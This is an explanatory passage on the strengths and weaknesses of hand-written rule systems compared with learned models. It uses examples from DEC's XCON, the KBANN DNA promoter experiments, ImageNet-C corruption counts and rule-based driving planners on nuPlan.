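| Old rule | The cabinet has no power supply and more than 7 units of free space | Install a power supply and subtract 7 units |
| New rule | The order includes a battery, not yet installed, and the cabinet has at least 4 units of free space | Install the battery and subtract 4 units |

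For example, a cabinet might have 10 free units. Before the change, the old rule fires and leaves 3 units. After the change, both rules match at the start. If the new rule fires first, it leaves 6 units, which is too few for the old rule to fire, so the computer has no power supply. This can happen even though nobody has edited the old rule and each rule is reasonable by itself.

Which rule fires first depends on how the program resolves such conflicts. The University of Hamburg's lecture notes *Pattern-directed Inference Systems* list several methods, including a preference for rules that match the most recent facts. Under that method, the computer would lack a power supply only if the battery's entry was newer than the facts that the old rule matches. An engineer who tested the new rule on only one order might therefore miss the fault.

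The fix is to add a condition so that the battery rule applies only after the cabinet has a power supply. But then only 3 units remain and the battery doesn't fit, so someone has to write another rule that adds a second cabinet.

6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Nearly all are harmless, since a rule about power supplies usually doesn't affect one about cable lengths. The engineer still has to know which pairs matter, and Wright and colleagues point out that DEC's products were too complex for one person to maintain the rules. DEC divided the rules into modules so that people could specialise.

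AT&T's engineers tried to avoid the problem by leaving out the order of the steps. Their program, PROSE, mostly stores statements about what a valid product looks like. For instance, two kinds of circuit pack share the seven slots on one type of shelf, so the number of one kind can be at most 7 minus the number of the other. Software checks whether the statements contradict each other. Wright and colleagues, describing their own system, report that these checks made the knowledge easier to maintain and improved the program's output, but they give no count of errors before and after.

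### Strict rules and variable DNA

A parts list either includes a battery or doesn't, but natural objects of the same kind are rarely identical. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) tested strict rules on data with this kind of variation. Their main task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene where an enzyme attaches to start copying that gene. The test set had 106 DNA sequences, each written as a string of 57 letters (A, G, C or T), and half were promoters.

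A colleague, Michiel Noordewier, took rules for promoters from the biological literature. A string counts as a promoter only if it meets three requirements:

- a pattern about 35 letters before the start of the gene, such as TTGACA beginning at exactly position −36;
- a pattern about 10 letters before the start, such as TATAAT;
- one of four longer-range patterns related to the shape of the DNA.

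Used alone, these rules labelled all 106 strings as non-promoters. They were wrong on the 53 that were promoters, which is no better than chance.

The rules fail because every requirement has to be met exactly. A sequence does not match if one letter differs or the pattern begins one position too early. Suppose real promoters have the expected letter at each of six positions 80% of the time, independently. Only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of them match the whole pattern. If about the same share meets each of the three requirements, fewer than 2% meet all of them, or about one promoter in 53.

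Each of the first two requirements has four alternative patterns, but three of the eight are redundant. For example, TTGACA at position −36 is redundant because any string that has it there also has TTGAC there, which is another of the alternatives.

### Using the rules to start a network

Towell and Shavlik did not discard the rules. Their method, KBANN, turns them into a neural network and then trains it on examples. Each rule becomes a unit whose output is

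1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ w·a − θ))),

where a is 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the condition's weight and θ is a threshold. The method starts with w = 4 for every condition and θ = 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions. It gives negative weights to conditions that must not hold.

For the six letters of TTGACA, θ is 22. If all six match, the sum is 24 and the output is 0.88. If only five match, the sum is 20 and the output is 0.12. The unit therefore starts out about as strict as the rule, but training can change that. Suppose one letter varies a lot in the examples, and training lowers its weight to 1 and θ to 19. A string missing only that letter now gives 0.73, while a string missing only one of the other five still gives 0.12.

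The table shows how many of the 106 strings each method got wrong. The counts for every method except the strict rules come from an earlier paper by Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1990). Each learning method was trained 106 times, each time on 105 strings, and tested on the one left out.

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
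| Strict rules | 53 |
| Decision tree (ID3) | 19 |
| Most similar known string | 13 |
| A biologist's hand-refined filters | 12 |
| Ordinary network, no rules | 8 |
| Network started from the rules (KBANN) | 4 |

One exception is the set of filters that the biologist Michael O'Neill made by hand after studying known promoters, which beat two of the learning methods. The promoter rules came from the conclusions of his paper but were not the same as his filters. The 53 errors are therefore fair evidence about strict use of the promoter rules, but not about everything a specialist can write down.

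The gap between 8 errors and 4 is also small. If the two networks differed on only four strings, KBANN would get all four right by luck alone one time in 16. The 1994 paper has better evidence that the rules helped. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's with very few training examples, and about 4 points lower with 80. KBANN came within five points of its final error rate after about 15 examples, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

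With plenty of data, the rules stopped helping. Towell and Shavlik also used 23 rules and 3,190 examples to try to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out unneeded stretches when it makes a protein. The rules alone were right 61% of the time, mainly because they nearly always answered "neither", which was correct for half of the examples. They recognised 40% of one type of junction and 3% of the other. With the largest training set, the network that started from these rules had an error rate two percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept it from finding a better solution.

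The researchers also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, even at one for every two original conditions. Rules that are too strict are therefore a good starting point for training, although they are useless by themselves. Reversing 30% of the conditions, so that a required letter became a forbidden one, made KBANN worse than a network with no rules.

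### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer wants to write a rule for each kind of damage to a photograph. ImageNet-C has 75 settings, each with one of 15 corruptions at one of five severities. But fog can come with motion blur, and the file may be compressed as well. The 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, each with 25 combinations of severities, and 455 groups of three, each with 125 combinations.

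| Corruptions at once | Calculation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 × 5 | 75 |
| Two | 105 × 25 | 2,625 |
| Three | 455 × 125 | 56,875 |

The order can also matter, because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise, while noise added after blurring is not smoothed. Counting both orders doubles the number of pairs to 5,250.

This is a count of cases, though, and one rule can cover many cases. If each kind of pack could number from 0 to 7, there would be 64 combinations, and AT&T's single formula for the seven slots separates the 36 that fit from the 28 that don't. Similarly, a rule that rejects any picture with too little contrast would cover fog, frost and dusk together. A combination needs its own rule only if the rules for its parts give the wrong result.

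Some combinations do behave differently from their parts. In the experiment by Ford and colleagues, noise and barely visible compression together reduced accuracy more than a developer would have expected from testing each separately. The large numbers in the table mainly show that testing every combination is impractical, which is true of learned systems as well. Nobody tests a network on all 56,875 triples, and training it against one corruption at a time can make it perform worse on others.

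### Thresholds and ties

A rule about contrast also needs a threshold, and contrast is never a perfect signal. Suppose a camera's contrast score averages 50 in clear air and 30 in fog, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A rule that flags scores below 40 as fog misses 16% of the foggy pictures and wrongly flags 16% of the clear ones. Raising the threshold to 50 cuts the misses to 2% but flags half of the clear pictures.

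The same overlap would limit a network that received only the contrast score. A network has an advantage over hand-written rules when it can combine several weak signals, such as contrast, colour and the sharpness of distant edges, because it is difficult to set their weights by hand. It isn't clear from NHTSA's public documents whether Tesla's visibility warning uses hand-set thresholds, a trained network or both.

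False alarms also add up across rules. If each of 75 rules wrongly fires on 1% of clear pictures, independently of the others, 53% of clear pictures (1 − 0.99⁷⁵) will trigger at least one rule. Real rules' false alarms would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but a threshold that seems strict for one rule can still be too loose for a large set.

Ambiguous inputs cause a different problem, because two rules can both match. Kwasny and Faisal worked with a program that analyses English sentences by looking at a few items at a time. Two of its rules deal with sentences that begin with "have":

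- "have", then a noun phrase, then a past participle: treat it as a question ("Have the children taken the bus?").
- "have", then a noun phrase, then an infinitive: treat it as a command ("Have the children take the bus.").

The rules work for "take" because its infinitive and past participle differ. But "put" has the same form for both, so "Have the children put on their coats" fits both rules. The punctuation mark at the end would show whether the sentence is a command or a question, but the program has to choose before it gets there. The original program broke ties with a fixed order of priority, so it would read every such sentence the same way.

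A fixed priority is sensible if one reading is much more common, but it can't represent uncertainty and is wrong whenever the rarer reading is correct. Kwasny and Faisal replaced the rules with a network trained to imitate them, and tested it on ungrammatical sentences and on words with more than one possible role. The network generally did better when trained on examples generated from the rules than on records of real sentences being analysed, partly because they had few such records. As with KBANN and the promoters, the written rules helped training most when other examples were scarce.

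People often call strict rule systems brittle, meaning that they work well on the cases their writers expected and fail abruptly on others. Kwasny and Faisal agree, and add that adding new rules often means readjusting the old ones. The promoter rules are a clear example of brittleness, while XCON is a weaker one because it was right on at least 95% of orders.

### A driving planner made of rules

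Hand-written rules have done better in driving than that history suggests. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go after other software has located nearby road users. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded human driving, puts a planner in control of a simulated car and scores it on collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule-based planner that beat the learned planners available at the time. The planner can follow the centre of the lane or a line one metre to either side, at any of five target speeds, which gives it 15 options. It simulates each option for a few seconds, scores the results and chooses the best.

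For each target speed, the acceleration comes from a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000:

acceleration = A × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here A is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the car should keep at speed v. The exponent δ sets how sharply the car stops accelerating near its target speed. The example uses δ = 4 and a car at half its target speed.

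| Gap to the vehicle ahead | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Twice the desired gap | 0.69 × A |
| Equal to the desired gap | −0.06 × A |
| Half the desired gap | −3.06 × A |

One general rule makes the car speed up, roughly hold its speed or brake hard, so nobody had to write a separate rule for each case. The count of combinations leaves out general rules like this.

nuPlan planners receive the positions of other vehicles as data and not as camera images, so the result doesn't show that rules cope well with fog or glare. Most of its scenes are also ordinary traffic. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) therefore built interPlan, a set of rarer situations such as construction zones, accident sites and pedestrians who step into the road. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, they report that neither rule-based nor learned planners could handle these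 safely.

The rule-based planner is designed to stay within a metre of the centre of its lane, so it cannot pass a car that blocks the lane completely. A programmer could add an option for overtaking, but would then need further rules about oncoming traffic, solid lines and when to give up. The best performer on interPlan was a hybrid in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carried it out.

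Learned planners have since caught up on nuPlan, partly with the help of rules. Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024) reported in *PLUTO* that their learned planner was the first to surpass the rule-based one, but a hand-written check helped to select the final path. The network that Zheng, Liang and colleagues described in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) scored below the rule-based planner on the standard test when used alone, and slightly above it when a rule-based step refined its output.

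### Repairing a rule and repairing a network

Engineers can read hand-written rules, find the one that caused an error and change it without changing the others. For example, if a list of phrases to delete from Whisper's transcripts includes one that people really say, an engineer can take it off the list.

Learned systems rarely allow such a local repair. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model detects fog from two signals that nearly always agree, and gives each a weight of 1. If a developer removes one signal and retrains the model, the weight of the other rises to about 2. Any error in the remaining signal then counts double, which the developer did not intend. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can work out such effects by hand. When Wang and colleagues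 retrained Whisper's whole decoder to output nothing for noise, it also stopped transcribing speech.

The advantage of rules shrinks as their number grows. In 1987 an engineer could still read each of XCON's 6,200 rules, but could not easily predict how editing one would affect the others. For both kinds of system, the practical safeguard is to rerun a large set of old cases after every change. Checking the results is easier for computer orders, where a configuration is either valid or not, than for road scenes, where people may disagree about the right manoeuvre.

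Hand-written rules can also cover a new situation before there are any examples of it. When DEC announced a new disk drive, an engineer could write rules for it from the technical drawings before anyone had ordered one. A network would have needed example orders, which did not yet exist. Promoters posed the opposite problem, because biologists had collected 53 examples but could not say exactly which variations still worked.
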